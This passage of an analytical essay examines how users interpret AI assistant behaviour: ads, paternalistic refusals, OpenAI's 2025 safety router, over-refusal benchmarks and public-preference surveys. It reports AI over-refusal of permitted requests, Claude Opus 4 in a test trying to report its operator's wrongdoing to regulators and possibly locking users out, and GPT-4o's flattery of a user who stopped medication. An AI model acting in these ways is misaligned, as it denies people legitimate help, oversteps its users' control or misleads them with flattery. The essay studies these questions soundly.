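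OpenAI openly tells free users who dislike the ads that they can pay for a higher tier or accept fewer free messages a day. Users who say these limits encourage people to pay are right, but nothing in the terms of the ads test supports the further claim that OpenAI makes free answers worse on purpose. Most users seem prepared to put up with the ads. In a poll of 409 people reported in Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT*, 83% said they would keep using free services that carried them.

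Communicate's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* describes an August 2026 audit of the live ads, which used 91 simulated accounts and found that lower-income users were more likely to see them. This finding does not address users' suspicion about the assistant's answers.

Because OpenAI lets free users opt out of ads, researchers could test directly whether ads influence ChatGPT's answers. They could ask the same shopping questions from free accounts that show ads and free accounts that have opted out, then count how often the answers recommend the advertised brands. They would need to confirm that both groups get the same model and repeat the questions many times, because recommendations vary by chance. Reliably detecting a rise from 30% to 35% would take roughly 1,400 answers from each group. Without such a test, users can't show that ads influence the answers, and they have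 only OpenAI's assurance that ads don't.

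## The belief that the assistant treats adults like children

When an assistant tells an adult to see a doctor instead of answering his medical question, he may feel that someone has decided he can't handle the answer. Unlike users who suspect a political or commercial agenda, he may accept that the company means well and still resent being treated this way.

### Protecting the user, the company or somebody else

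If a retired nurse asks how much of a common painkiller is dangerous, and the assistant only tells her to talk to a pharmacist, she may conclude that the company is being paternalistic and thinks it knows what is good for her. Or she may conclude that it is protecting itself from lawsuits and bad press. The company may also be worried that someone else asking the same question wants to poison a relative.

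All three reasons can produce the same reply, but getting her an answer would take a different change in each case.

| Reason for caution | What would help | What would not help |
|---|---|---|
| The user might harm herself | Letting her show that she understands the risk and choose for herself | A law that shields the company from lawsuits |
| Someone might sue or criticise the company | Clearer limits on what the company is legally responsible for | Convincing the company that she is competent |
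| Somebody else might get hurt | Checking who she is, or a more accurate filter | Her consent, because she is not the one at risk |

A company can have several of these reasons at once. Giving a crisis line number, for example, may help the user and also help the company in court.

### The safety router of September 2025

On 26 August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had helped him explore ways to kill himself. The same day, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) referred to "recent heartbreaking cases" and acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long conversations. The model might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, then give an answer that goes against those safeguards many messages later.

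The American Bazaar, citing The Wall Street Journal, describes another case from that August. Stein-Erik Soelberg, who had a history of mental illness, allegedly used ChatGPT to confirm his belief in a conspiracy against him. He killed his mother and then himself.

OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025) announced parental controls and a safety router. When the system detected signs of acute distress, it would send the conversation to a reasoning model, "regardless of which model a person first selected". Reasoning models spend longer on a problem before answering, and OpenAI had found in tests that they follow safety guidelines more consistently.

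Later that month, ChatGPT users began noticing replies that did not seem to come from the model they had chosen. The Decoder reports that a user called Lex analysed the switches and found that even harmless emotional or personal messages often went to a stricter model labelled "gpt-5-chat-safety". Questions about the model's own persona or awareness also triggered the switch. Users identified what seemed to be a second hidden model, "gpt-5-a-t-mini", for messages that might be asking for something illegal.

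Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then confirmed that OpenAI was testing a router. He said it could switch models when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", one message at a time and only temporarily (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Someone chatting with GPT-4o might therefore get one reply about her divorce from a different model and the next from GPT-4o again. Turley added that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked, but a user would only think to ask if she already suspected a switch.

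In *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, Nield quotes a user who complained of "silent overrides, secret safety routers" and wrote that adults deserve to choose their own model. Even paying users could not turn the router off. Nield compares this to watching television with the parental controls locked on and no children in the house. OpenAI had announced the router and its own parental controls together, which may have encouraged the comparison.

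The users were right that ChatGPT was switching models without telling them, and that it did so for messages that showed no sign of a crisis. "Secret" was an exaggeration, since OpenAI had announced the plan weeks earlier. But OpenAI had given acute distress as its example, and "sensitive and emotional topics" covers far more conversations.

The router also fits the definition of paternalism, because it overrides a user's choice for her own benefit without asking her. That doesn't settle whether it is wrong. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that if someone is about to cross a dangerous bridge, others should generally warn him and let him decide. He made exceptions for children, delirious people, and anyone too agitated to think clearly. A person in acute distress arguably falls under the last exception, but someone who wants to talk about a divorce usually doesn't.

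The timing fits a fear of lawsuits as well as it fits remorse over the deaths. OpenAI wrote in August that it had planned to share more after its next major update, but that the recent cases had made it important to do so sooner. An opt-out would satisfy adults who object to paternalism, but it would give OpenAI only limited protection in court. Soelberg's mother, for instance, could not have consented to a risk that her son accepted.

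### Refusals in conversations about mental health

In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied how people experience refusals when they turn to a chatbot for mental health support. They surveyed 32 users and 21 mental health professionals in the United States, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. Thirteen of the 32 users had been refused while seeking support.

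One man told a chatbot that alcohol made him more tired as he got older. It replied that it could not give medical advice and that he should speak to a doctor. "I'm not stupid," he told the interviewer, and said such advice was "infantilizing" him. He also began to wonder what the company might do with what he had shared. Another user, who has a disability, felt shame when a chatbot said she was raising something inappropriate. She found suggestions to take a walk worse than useless.

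A third participant, who used ChatGPT for spiritual guidance, was thinking about the ritual use of a prayer when ChatGPT replied, "I can't break curses for you." This participant called blunt refusals "corporate" and compared the hurt to "institutional carelessness". The participant felt that nobody at the company cared, which is nearly the opposite of the first man's complaint that it was supervising him too closely. A stock reply can give both impressions because it offers advice without showing that anyone has understood the request.

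Some users changed their minds. One was furious when ChatGPT stopped discussing a subject with him, but later said that it "did the right thing by telling me to seek assistance". He lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre, whereas the woman with the disability was wary of the 988 crisis line because a call can bring the police to someone's door.

The professionals generally supported referrals, citing their duty to do no harm. One pointed out that nobody can know how a user in crisis will interpret a chatbot's reply. But another said a bare hotline number can feel as if the AI is "hanging up on them", and one thought a hopeless person might conclude that even the AI did not want to help. A clinician would ask more questions before deciding how serious the danger was. Users wanted this too, along with a plain explanation of the chatbot's limits before they confided in it.

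Professionals gave refusals an average rating of 4.07 and users gave them 3.64, on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. With so few people, that difference could easily be chance. The scenarios came mainly from online complaints and the participants volunteered, so the study can't show how common these reactions are.

Tang and colleagues also warn that laws such as California's SB 243 may encourage standard replies that are easy to defend in court but take little account of the person. SB 243, which the governor signed in October 2025, requires chatbot operators to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. It can't explain the refusals that users reported in the survey, because the survey took place in August 2025.

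### Empathy and caution in newer models

Some users thought that OpenAI's newer models had lost the empathy of GPT-4o, a complaint behind the #Keep4o campaign. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested this with 14 conversations scripted by a clinical psychologist, each with ten user messages. They ran every conversation five times on each of three models. An automated judge scored the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10 on several scales, including "advice safety", which meant avoiding harmful advice and leaving professional matters to professionals.

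| Measure | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were not statistically significant, but those in crisis detection and advice safety were. GPT-4o most consistently sent people to a doctor, and the newer models were more willing to give advice themselves. These results are evidence against one possible reason for disliking the newer models, that they won't engage with personal problems.

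GPT-4o was also worse at noticing danger. In a scenario about a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm, its average score for crisis detection fell to 3.6 early in the conversation, while GPT-5-mini's never dropped below 7.8.

The test does not prove that users imagined the change. Average empathy scores close to 9 leave little room for one model to score higher than another, and no human checked the automated ratings, which came from a tool made by Michael Keeman's company. The researchers used GPT-5-mini through OpenAI's developer interface, not the full GPT-5 or the "gpt-5-chat-safety" model that routed users encountered. A reply can also score well for acknowledging someone's feelings yet lack the tone that a particular user had grown fond of.

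### Why false alarms do not settle the matter

The GPT-4o results give OpenAI a better reason for its router than critics usually acknowledge, because the model users wanted to keep was the most likely to miss a crisis. The router could be justified even if nearly everyone it affects has a valid complaint.

In an invented example, 100 out of 100,000 emotional conversations involve somebody in real danger. The router catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 5% of the others, or 4,995 conversations, so about 98% of the people it moves to the stricter model are in no danger. Almost everyone who posts an angry complaint about the router will therefore be right about their own case. But 90 people in danger have also reached a model that is better at recognising a crisis, and they are unlikely to post about it. Complaints alone aren't enough to judge whether this is a good trade, because that depends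 on how much the stricter model helps those 90 people and how badly it serves the rest.

People in a crisis are also the least able to judge whether they need a more cautious assistant. The man who had been angry with ChatGPT was glad of its advice only later. This is a reason to set safeguards in advance and not let users switch all of them off during a crisis.

Other critics think that companies are not cautious enough. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) reports that a watchdog group found the product poses an "unacceptable risk" to children. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, Elgan's *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (2026) objected that adults were not getting the same protections. In his view, OpenAI had admitted that it knew how to make ChatGPT less harmful and had chosen not to for adults.

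Better information could reduce mistakes. OpenAI has developed "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation into later ones, because a message can look harmless without its history. It keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns, but they will not reassure a user who already feels watched.

### Filters that make no judgment about the user

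Some refusals that seem patronising come from rules with a different purpose. The AI Downside's *‘Responsible AI at Work’* (2026) collects complaints about Claude from Hacker News. One person was converting a poetry book to text when Claude blocked the output, although the book was in the public domain. In a discussion full of complaints about Claude's scruples, the block was easy to mistake for more moralising.

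A commenter called smitop suggested that a copyright filter had caused the block. Anthropic uses a filter that detects copyrighted text in Claude's output and blocks it. The book had entered the public domain in the United States on 1 January 2026, and Anthropic had probably not removed it from the filter. Anthropic has stated that such blocks "do not reflect Anthropic's judgments about the propriety of any content". Smitop was guessing about the outdated entry, but the guess fits the facts better than a moral objection to old poems. If the guess is right, Anthropic blocked the text to protect itself from liability, and readers could not lift the block by proving that they are responsible adults. Anthropic would have to update the filter.

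Another commenter accused Anthropic of "an unacceptable level of paternalism" because a model had refused to translate an article about immigration. He learned of the refusal from an interview, and his account does not quote the model's response. The reason for the refusal could have been political caution, copyright or chance.

Filters against dangerous biology mainly protect people other than the user. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it deliberately blocked the model from answering almost all biology questions. A classifier, a small AI system used as a filter, passed them to a less capable model instead. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Fable 5 could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon, and that harmful and beneficial research often look alike. For example, scientists developing captopril, a drug for high blood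 pressure, had to isolate the toxic parts of a snake venom.

A woman who asked what her blood test meant could therefore get a weaker model, though nobody doubted she could handle the answer. The classifier was too crude to tell her question from a dangerous one. Anthropic knew this would frustrate people but judged it better than delaying the model by weeks or months. An update in August reduced biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* notes that the main biology and cybersecurity filters notify users when triggered, which ChatGPT's router did not do in 2025.

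### How often assistants refuse harmless requests

One bad experience is weak evidence of how restrictive an assistant is. Grush (2026), in *I used to love Claude*, describes asking Claude to help with a short story in which aliens cast doubt on religious history. It refused, however often he explained that the story was fiction. When he tried the same prompts in a new conversation with the same model, Claude Sonnet 5, it complied without objection. Grush suspects that Anthropic tightened its safeguards after the American government called Fable 5 a security risk, but the different responses may be due to chance. In a poll attached to his article, 36% of 168 votes were for "way too preachy" and 39% were for no problems at all.

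Refusals of everyday requests are fairly rare. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), three models with public weights refused between 2.3% and 4.3% of 100,000 real requests from WildChat. Some of those requests may have been harmful, so the rate of over-refusal is probably lower. At these rates, someone who makes 20 requests a week would get a refusal roughly every one to two weeks. Commercial products with extra filters may refuse more often, and people who write about medicine or crime will see more refusals than people who write about gardening.

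Researchers also measure over-refusal with sets of harmless requests that look dangerous. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran several of these tests on six models in August. The models almost always passed the older tests, which are therefore of little use for comparing current models.

Models differ far more on biology. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models 141 requests for help with protein design. A third were benign, a third borderline and a third "dual-use", meaning the work could serve good or harmful ends. Refusal rates ran from 0.1% to 94.6%. Claude models refused far more often than most others, and 99.8% of their refusals fell under one reason, safety policy. Changing the system prompt moved their refusal rates by at most 6.7 percentage points, compared with 26.7 to 86.7 points for other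 companies' models in the same check. Weidener and colleagues think most of these refusals came from the service around the models, not from the models' own reasoning about each case.

They also found that models that refused more often did not necessarily refuse more accurately. They measured accuracy as the share of dual-use requests a model refused minus the share of benign requests it refused. Grok 4.20 scored highest, although six models refused more often overall. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at catching dual-use requests. Biologists' complaint about needless refusals therefore had solid support in May 2026.

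This separation between models and filters helps explain how users' complaints and companies' claims can both be true. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, reports that the model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics. It also acknowledges that the classifiers around Fable 5.1, which subscribers get together with the model, would continue to block some harmless uses "out of an abundance of caution". For the original Fable 5, *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that one outside tester saw a switch to the weaker model on about 8% of tasks, and another recorded refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

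### Helping people break bad rules

Tests of over-refusal usually assume that the request is harmless. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) studies requests to break rules that do not deserve compliance. A user might want to get round a housing policy that discriminates against families, or a workplace rule that her employer changed retroactively. In each case, whoever made the rule had no authority to do so, the rule was unjust or absurd, the authority applied it unfairly, or the user had a good reason for an exception. For comparison, the study also includes requests to evade fair rules.

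The researchers used an AI model to write 1,290 such requests and gave them to 18 model versions from seven families. Models failed to give usable help with 75.4% of the requests about bad rules. This figure includes sympathetic replies that suggested a lawyer or a formal complaint, because the users had asked for a way round the rule. Many of the requests required knowledge that could itself be dangerous, such as how to defeat a security system. Models still refused 59.6% of the remaining requests.

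The models distinguished between bad and fair rules to some extent, helping with 24.6% of requests to evade bad rules and only 4.2% of requests to evade fair ones. Grok 4 helped most often with bad rules, at 58%, but it also helped with a third of requests to evade fair ones. In more than half of the refusals, the model discussed whether the rule deserved compliance before declining. A tenant may find such a reply especially condescending, since the model discusses her objection seriously and still won't help.

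This pattern looks more like a general suspicion of rule-breaking than a low opinion of the user. Some of the refusals may still have been paternalistic in the strict sense. The judge found that about 70% of the unhelpful replies raised a separate danger, which could include legal trouble for the user. Pattison and colleagues suspect this figure is too high, and human reviewers agreed that the judge found such dangers too readily.

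An assistant also gets only one side of a dispute. The researchers kept only cases in which a reasonable person would see the injustice immediately, and they intended the model to take the user's account as true. A real tenant, though, may not mention that the rule protects a neighbour, and she may be better off challenging the rule openly than using a trick that gets her evicted. These are good reasons for caution when the facts are in doubt, but weaker ones when the user's account is clear, the rule is indefensible and breaking it would hurt nobody.

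### Proving that one is an adult

Adults who want fewer restrictions may have to prove their age, either to unlock an adult mode or to keep using the product. In September 2026 Anthropic made Claude unavailable to minors. The AI Downside's *‘I’ll Simply Cancel’* (2026) quotes users who expected identity checks to follow and said they would leave rather than submit to one. They objected to handing over personal documents rather than to a refusal. Still, a company can't reliably treat adults differently from children without some way to tell them apart.

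An age check also would not address every reason for caution. It would show that the retired nurse is over 18, but not whether she is in crisis or who the painkiller is for.

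## What people say they want: obedience or judgment

Most of the complaints described so far came from people who had just failed to get what they asked for. Surveys and public deliberations also reach people whom an assistant has never refused, and some who don't use AI at all. Hardly any of these studies ask directly whether an assistant should obey its user. They ask which rules it should follow, which of several replies is best, or what companies should let it do, and people's answers vary depending on which question they are asked.

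### Rules that people write for an assistant

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed rules that 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries wrote for an AI. The question began "Imagine you are instructing an AI language model how to behave" and asked for two to five sentences. Truthfulness came up most often, in 49% of answers. Only 5% asked for obedience, and three people asked for the opposite.

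The question already assumed that the model would try to follow whatever the participant wrote, so few people had a reason to add that it should. The other 95% therefore don't necessarily want an assistant that decides for itself. The count is also uncertain, because two people who sorted the same answers agreed only moderately. The main annotator noticed that seeing a language model's labels had made her more alert to requests for obedience, which may have raised the figure.

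Eighteen per cent of participants objected to an AI that is biased or tries to influence its users, often because they wanted to make their own decisions. Participants disagreed about guardrails, the restrictions on what a model will produce. Of the 11% who mentioned guardrails, 65% wanted them, 23% rejected them and the rest had mixed feelings. One participant with mixed feelings had asked a model to play a transphobic parent so they could rehearse coming out, and the model had refused. Many in the mixed-feelings group wanted guardrails that a user could override after a warning.

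In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, invited about 1,000 Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) reports that participants could vote on existing rules or add their own. Researchers then trained a model on the resulting "public constitution". *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) compares it with a model trained on a developer's rules. On contentious topics, the public's model tended to reframe the matter positively where the other refused, though a user who wanted a direct answer might still be annoyed. Participants had not voted for this behaviour specifically; it emerged from training on all the rules together.

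### Replies to somebody else's request

People may agree on a rule but not on what it requires. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each read between five and 20 requests from an imaginary user and ranked four possible replies to each. OpenAI also had a model rank the replies according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with that ranking about 80% of the time. If OpenAI counted pairs of replies, a random ranking would have agreed 50% of the time.

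The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) names two changes that participants favoured but OpenAI did not adopt: political content tailored to particular audiences and erotica for adults. On both subjects, participants wanted a more permissive assistant than the company did. But they judged each reply in isolation, so they did not have to weigh, for example, erotica for adults against the safety of children.

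The same participants rated criteria for a good reply from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this), and could add their own. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a manager who thinks women are too emotional for leadership and asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. On average, participants opposed helping him even within the law. They wanted the assistant to warn him about penalties and challenge the stereotype. They also wanted it to state a clear moral objection in a neutral tone, without scolding him, which would be hard to do in one reply.

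In another example, the user asks about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. According to one positively rated criterion, the assistant should stick to the advantages and leave out moral commentary. According to others, it should discuss the effect on women, and this point was included in the shortlist of compatible criteria. Here the participants favoured unrequested comment of the sort users complain about. However, some criteria were rated only by the person who wrote them, so a positive rating doesn't always mean that a majority agreed.

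All these participants were judging a stranger's request. The manager would presumably have rated the replies differently.

### Information and action

In April 2026 YouGov asked 1,082 American adults whether publicly available AI tools "should or should not be allowed" to do 15 things (*AI Usage poll results*, 2026). Each person answered about ten of the 15, chosen at random. The table shows nine of the 15.

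| Activity | Should be allowed | Should not be allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for making illegal drugs | 4% | 86% |
| Instructions for self-harm, or encouragement of it | 4% | 86% |
| Hate speech against protected groups | 5% | 85% |
| Instructions for making weapons | 7% | 76% |
| Recommendations on how to vote | 8% | 73% |
| Definitive diagnoses or treatment plans | 18% | 59% |
| Medical information without a definitive diagnosis | 27% | 54% |
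| Personalised legal advice | 27% | 45% |
| Advice on investments and finance | 39% | 34% |

Respondents were no more lenient about harm to oneself than about harm to others, although Mill would have let a competent adult take the risk. But the self-harm item combined instructions with encouragement, and few people would defend encouragement. It is more surprising that most of these respondents would forbid AI tools from giving medical information at all, since users complain when an assistant sends them to a doctor. Some respondents may have little idea what users would lose under such a ban, since 31% said they never use AI.

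People elsewhere are also wary of what AI might write. In a survey of 33 countries described by FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, fewer than half of respondents in each country supported letting AI generate content that might offend religious beliefs or insult the national flag.

Wanting AI to refuse a long list of requests is different from wanting it to use moral judgment. In YouGov's *AI poll results* (2026), a survey of 1,099 American adults from the same week, 23% trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to make ethical decisions, compared with 47% for providing accurate information. A person can distrust an assistant's ethics and want it to follow firm prohibitions without contradiction, if somebody else writes the prohibitions.

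*Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) reports a similar result from an experiment with 302 people. Participants found AI more ethically suitable for checking that others comply with moral rules than for making moral decisions. The difference was modest. A random participant judging AI as a checker would give it a higher rating than one judging it as a decision-maker about 60% of the time. Participants often explained that AI lacks ulterior motives and so wouldn't relax the rules out of self-interest. Users who believe that an assistant serves its owner's politics or advertisers have no reason to see it that way.

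In an international survey of more than 1,000 people, about eight in ten preferred AI systems that ask permission before acting, even if that makes them slower. The question concerned AI acting on a person's behalf in high-stakes settings, such as handling money, suggesting medical actions or organising family logistics. *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports the results, which come from the sixth round of the Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues survey series.

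A deliberation in November 2025 reached a similar result. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes how 503 people in the United States and India read balanced briefings, questioned experts and talked in small groups. They favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones, but became more open to these if the agent had to get approval before finalising an action. Meta, one of the companies involved, gives the same account in its *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026).

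Asking permission leaves the decision with the user, but the agent still has to judge which steps are important enough to ask about. An agent that asks about every step would do what the survey respondents said they wanted, but it would exhaust them. The AMD report on Claude Code counted needless requests for permission as a fault.

### One rule for oneself and another for others

The best-known evidence that people want different machines for themselves and for everyone else comes from research on self-driving cars. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reports six online studies, run with Americans in 2015, about a self-driving car that must either kill several pedestrians or sacrifice its own passenger. In a study of 182 people, 76% thought it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians.

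But people were reluctant to buy such a car themselves. In a study of 259 people who imagined themselves and a relative on board, the median likelihood of buying it was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that always protected its passengers. Participants were also reluctant to have the government require the sacrifice. Among 393 people in another study, the median likelihood of buying a car was 21 with such a regulation and 59 without it. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because everybody would be safer if all cars minimised deaths, yet each buyer has a reason to choose one that doesn't. They add that the regulation could lead to more deaths if it put people off buying cars that are safer overall.

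A similar dilemma could exist for assistants. A chemistry teacher might want other people's assistants to refuse questions about explosives and her own to answer them. She knows that she is harmless but doesn't know that about strangers, so both preferences could come from concern for safety rather than from selfishness like the car buyer's. But a company can't exempt every user based on what that user knows about herself.

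No published study seems to have asked the same people about both their own requests to an assistant and a stranger's. YouGov's health figures come close. Thirty per cent of respondents had used AI for health advice and another 22% would consider it, while 54% would forbid it from giving medical information. The 52% who had used it or would consider it and the 54% who would forbid it add up to 106%, so the overlap could be as small as 6%, which is about what sampling error could produce. "Health advice" might also mean a diet plan to one person and a drug dosage to another.

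The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI*, which covers seven rounds with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries, finds that people apply a different standard to children. Two-thirds of participants used AI for emotional support at least once a month, yet 73.1% supported actively discouraging children's attachment to it. Parents who hold this view may simply think children need more protection, so the result doesn't show that adults want stricter assistants for other adults.

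A proper test could present the same borderline request in three ways. The request might be to say which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed. Some participants would read it as their own question, others as a stranger's, and others as part of a proposed law about what every assistant must refuse. Researchers could then ask which assistant each participant would pay for, since the gap in the car studies appeared when people thought about buying.

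### Assistants that disobey or report their users

People judge an assistant more severely for acting against a user's instructions than for declining a request, which leaves the user free to go elsewhere. In one of the conversations Banks invented, an AI rejects a person's instructions and passes information to a superior in what looks like a military hierarchy. Twenty of the 28 participants called this bad behaviour, and one described it as "pretty much rebellion". Five had mixed views, mostly because they thought the AI seemed concerned with safety and was probably right to act even if it broke protocol. Some found the story unrealistic because the chatbots they knew were sycophantic.

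Obedience can be dangerous when a machine acts in the physical world. *When Robots Say No* (2025) simulated robots that receive risky commands. A robot that always complied scored 70.2% on a measure of unsafe behaviour, compared with 25.8% for a second robot that refused commands above a certain risk. A third, trained by trial and error, scored 0.5%, but it refused nearly twice as often as the second, and 22% of its refusals were unjustified. The accompanying study of people had 54 participants, most of them aged 18 to 24, and all ten of its scenarios involved a clearly risky request.

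The sharpest public reaction to a disobedient assistant came in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a system card, a report on the model's tests and risks. In one test, the model worked for an imaginary drug company and had access to email. It found signs that the company had falsified clinical trial data and tried to report this to the American drug regulator. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, wrote on X that in such cases the model might contact the press or regulators, or lock users out of their systems. Emad Mostaque, the founder of the AI company Stability AI, called this "a massive betrayal of trust". Other critics asked what would happen when the model misread an innocent request.

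Bowman deleted the post and explained that the behaviour appeared only in tests with unusually free access to tools and very unusual instructions. The instructions had told the model to act boldly on its values and follow its conscience. In the terms of OpenAI's chain of command, the model was following the operator when it acted against the wrongdoing. The critics' fear was still reasonable, since another operator could write similar instructions and the model might be wrong. The reaction came largely from developers and AI enthusiasts on X, so it doesn't measure what the public thinks.

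*Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) argues that artificial agents should be able to report wrongdoing, partly because laws are weak. It borrows a definition of whistleblowing as a deliberate disclosure that nobody is obliged to make. By that definition, an agent that sends a report because a rule requires it isn't blowing the whistle. The proposal therefore depends on the agent's own discretion, which is what alarmed people about Opus 4.

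Nine months later, many people were angry that an AI company had reported too little. In February 2026 a shooter killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account months earlier but had not told the police. Michael Geist (2026), a Canadian law professor, writes that the company's standard was an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", and that it had found none. OpenAI has since changed its rules on referring users to the police. In *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, Diab points out that the police already knew the shooter well, and argues that AI companies lack the context to tell which threats are real.

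Polls on reporting give very different answers:

- El Shennawy (2026), in *The vast majority of you think AI chatbot firms should report*, describes a survey of subscribers to The Logic, a Canadian business news site, published two months after the shooting. It asked whether they supported the government "requiring that chatbot companies report suspected violence". Seventy-seven per cent said yes and 10% said no.
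- YouGov's *Privacy and Government Surveillance poll results* (2026) asked 1,003 American adults in June whether technology companies have a greater obligation to protect customers' privacy or to help the government fight terrorism and crime. Sixty-two per cent chose privacy and 20% chose helping the government.

National attitudes may explain some of the gap, but differences between the questions probably explain more. The Canadian question described violence and mentioned no downside. The American question made people choose between two desirable things and covered ordinary companies as well as chatbots. The Canadian respondents were also paying readers of a business site, not a representative sample. They cared about privacy too, and fewer than 1% of them "greatly" trusted technology companies with their personal information.

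Both polls asked about reporting by companies. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, October 2026) describes a Florida woman who faced a felony charge after telling Claude about her violent ideas. In that case too, the company made the report. Someone could support reporting by companies and still object to a model that emails the police on its own initiative.

### Assistants that agree too readily

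A month before Opus 4 came out, users complained about the opposite fault. OpenAI updated GPT-4o on 25 April 2025, and within days people were posting examples of its absurd flattery. In one widely shared exchange, ChatGPT praised a user who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it.

OpenAI said the update relied too heavily on short-term feedback, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company had tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers said the behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. Users were therefore complaining partly about flattery that users themselves had rewarded. Praise is pleasant in a single reply and becomes suspicious only when the assistant praises everything.

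*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) cites a 2026 *Science* study by Myra Cheng and colleagues that measured the same conflict. After discussing a personal quarrel with a flattering model, participants were surer that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated its replies as better and were more inclined to use it again. People may not act on such stated intentions. The citing paper found that people preferred AI's advice to human advice, but neither kind of advice changed what they did when money was at stake.

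In the 2025 Global Dialogues, 44.5% of participants said that using AI had left them more certain of their beliefs, and 4.8% said it had left them less certain. The AI may have flattered them, or sometimes confirmed things that were true, or both.

### Stated preferences and ratings given in use

The people Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale studied often asked AI to admit uncertainty. "If you do not know an answer, don't make one up," one wrote. Yet participants in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals. At the end of the session, participants whose system had explained its refusals rated refusals in general about a third of a point higher. Whether it had refused two questions or four made no detectable difference. People may sincerely want an honest assistant and still dislike not getting an answer.

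Votes on ethical refusals seem to conflict with stated preferences in a similar way. These refusals did badly on Chatbot Arena. But when Hitzig and colleagues scored five OpenAI models against their participants' criteria, an internal version that complies more often with potentially harmful requests scored lowest. Part of this conflict may come from the requests themselves rather than from the difference between stating a preference and using a product. Arena voters wrote their own requests, most of them harmless, while participants in the Hitzig study judged contested requests from an imaginary stranger.

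The OpenAI project also tested how well people's criteria predict their choices. The researchers wrote new replies to 140 of the requests and asked 982 people, most of whom had taken part in the original study, to rank them. Individuals preferred the reply that better met the criteria a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The criteria predicted the group's combined ranking better, putting about 75% of pairs in the right order. A company could use such criteria to estimate what a large group will prefer, but they are much less useful for predicting what an individual user will prefer.

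Experience with an assistant may also influence what people think it ought to do. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, the kind of reply accounted for about 22% of the variation in participants' ethical judgments, while the imagined user's purpose, harmless or harmful, accounted for 0.04%. Most people would probably say in a survey that purpose matters a great deal.

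## How beliefs about motive become demands, and how companies and governments have answered

People who complain about an assistant tend to want remedies that fit the motive they suspect. An age check may satisfy adults who feel treated like children, but it won't help users who think the company weakened its model to save money. Those users are more likely to want a promise to keep old versions running.

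| Belief | Remedy it suggests | What users would gain |
|---|---|---|
| The model is lazy, or the company has weakened it to save money | Fixed versions, notice of changes, a display of the model in use | Choice and honesty |
| The company is pushing an agenda | Neutral answers, published instructions | Honesty |
| The company treats adults like children | Adult settings, waivers | Choice |
| The machine has a will of its own | Tighter human control | Obedience, though not necessarily to the user |

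Most of these remedies don't require an assistant to do whatever its user asks. A company can give notice of a new version that refuses just as often as the old one. Published instructions let a user see why the assistant declined, but don't make it comply. An adult setting lets the assistant do more, but only on subjects the company chooses.

The demand for tighter control is the closest to a demand for obedience, but people can disagree about who should be in control. The developers who were angry about Claude Opus 4 wanted a model that would never act against its own customers. A government worried about the same behaviour might care more that the maker can always correct the model or shut it down.

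So far, this link between beliefs and remedies rests only on reasoning. The protests over GPT-4o in August 2025 provide a partial test of it.

### The #Keep4o protests

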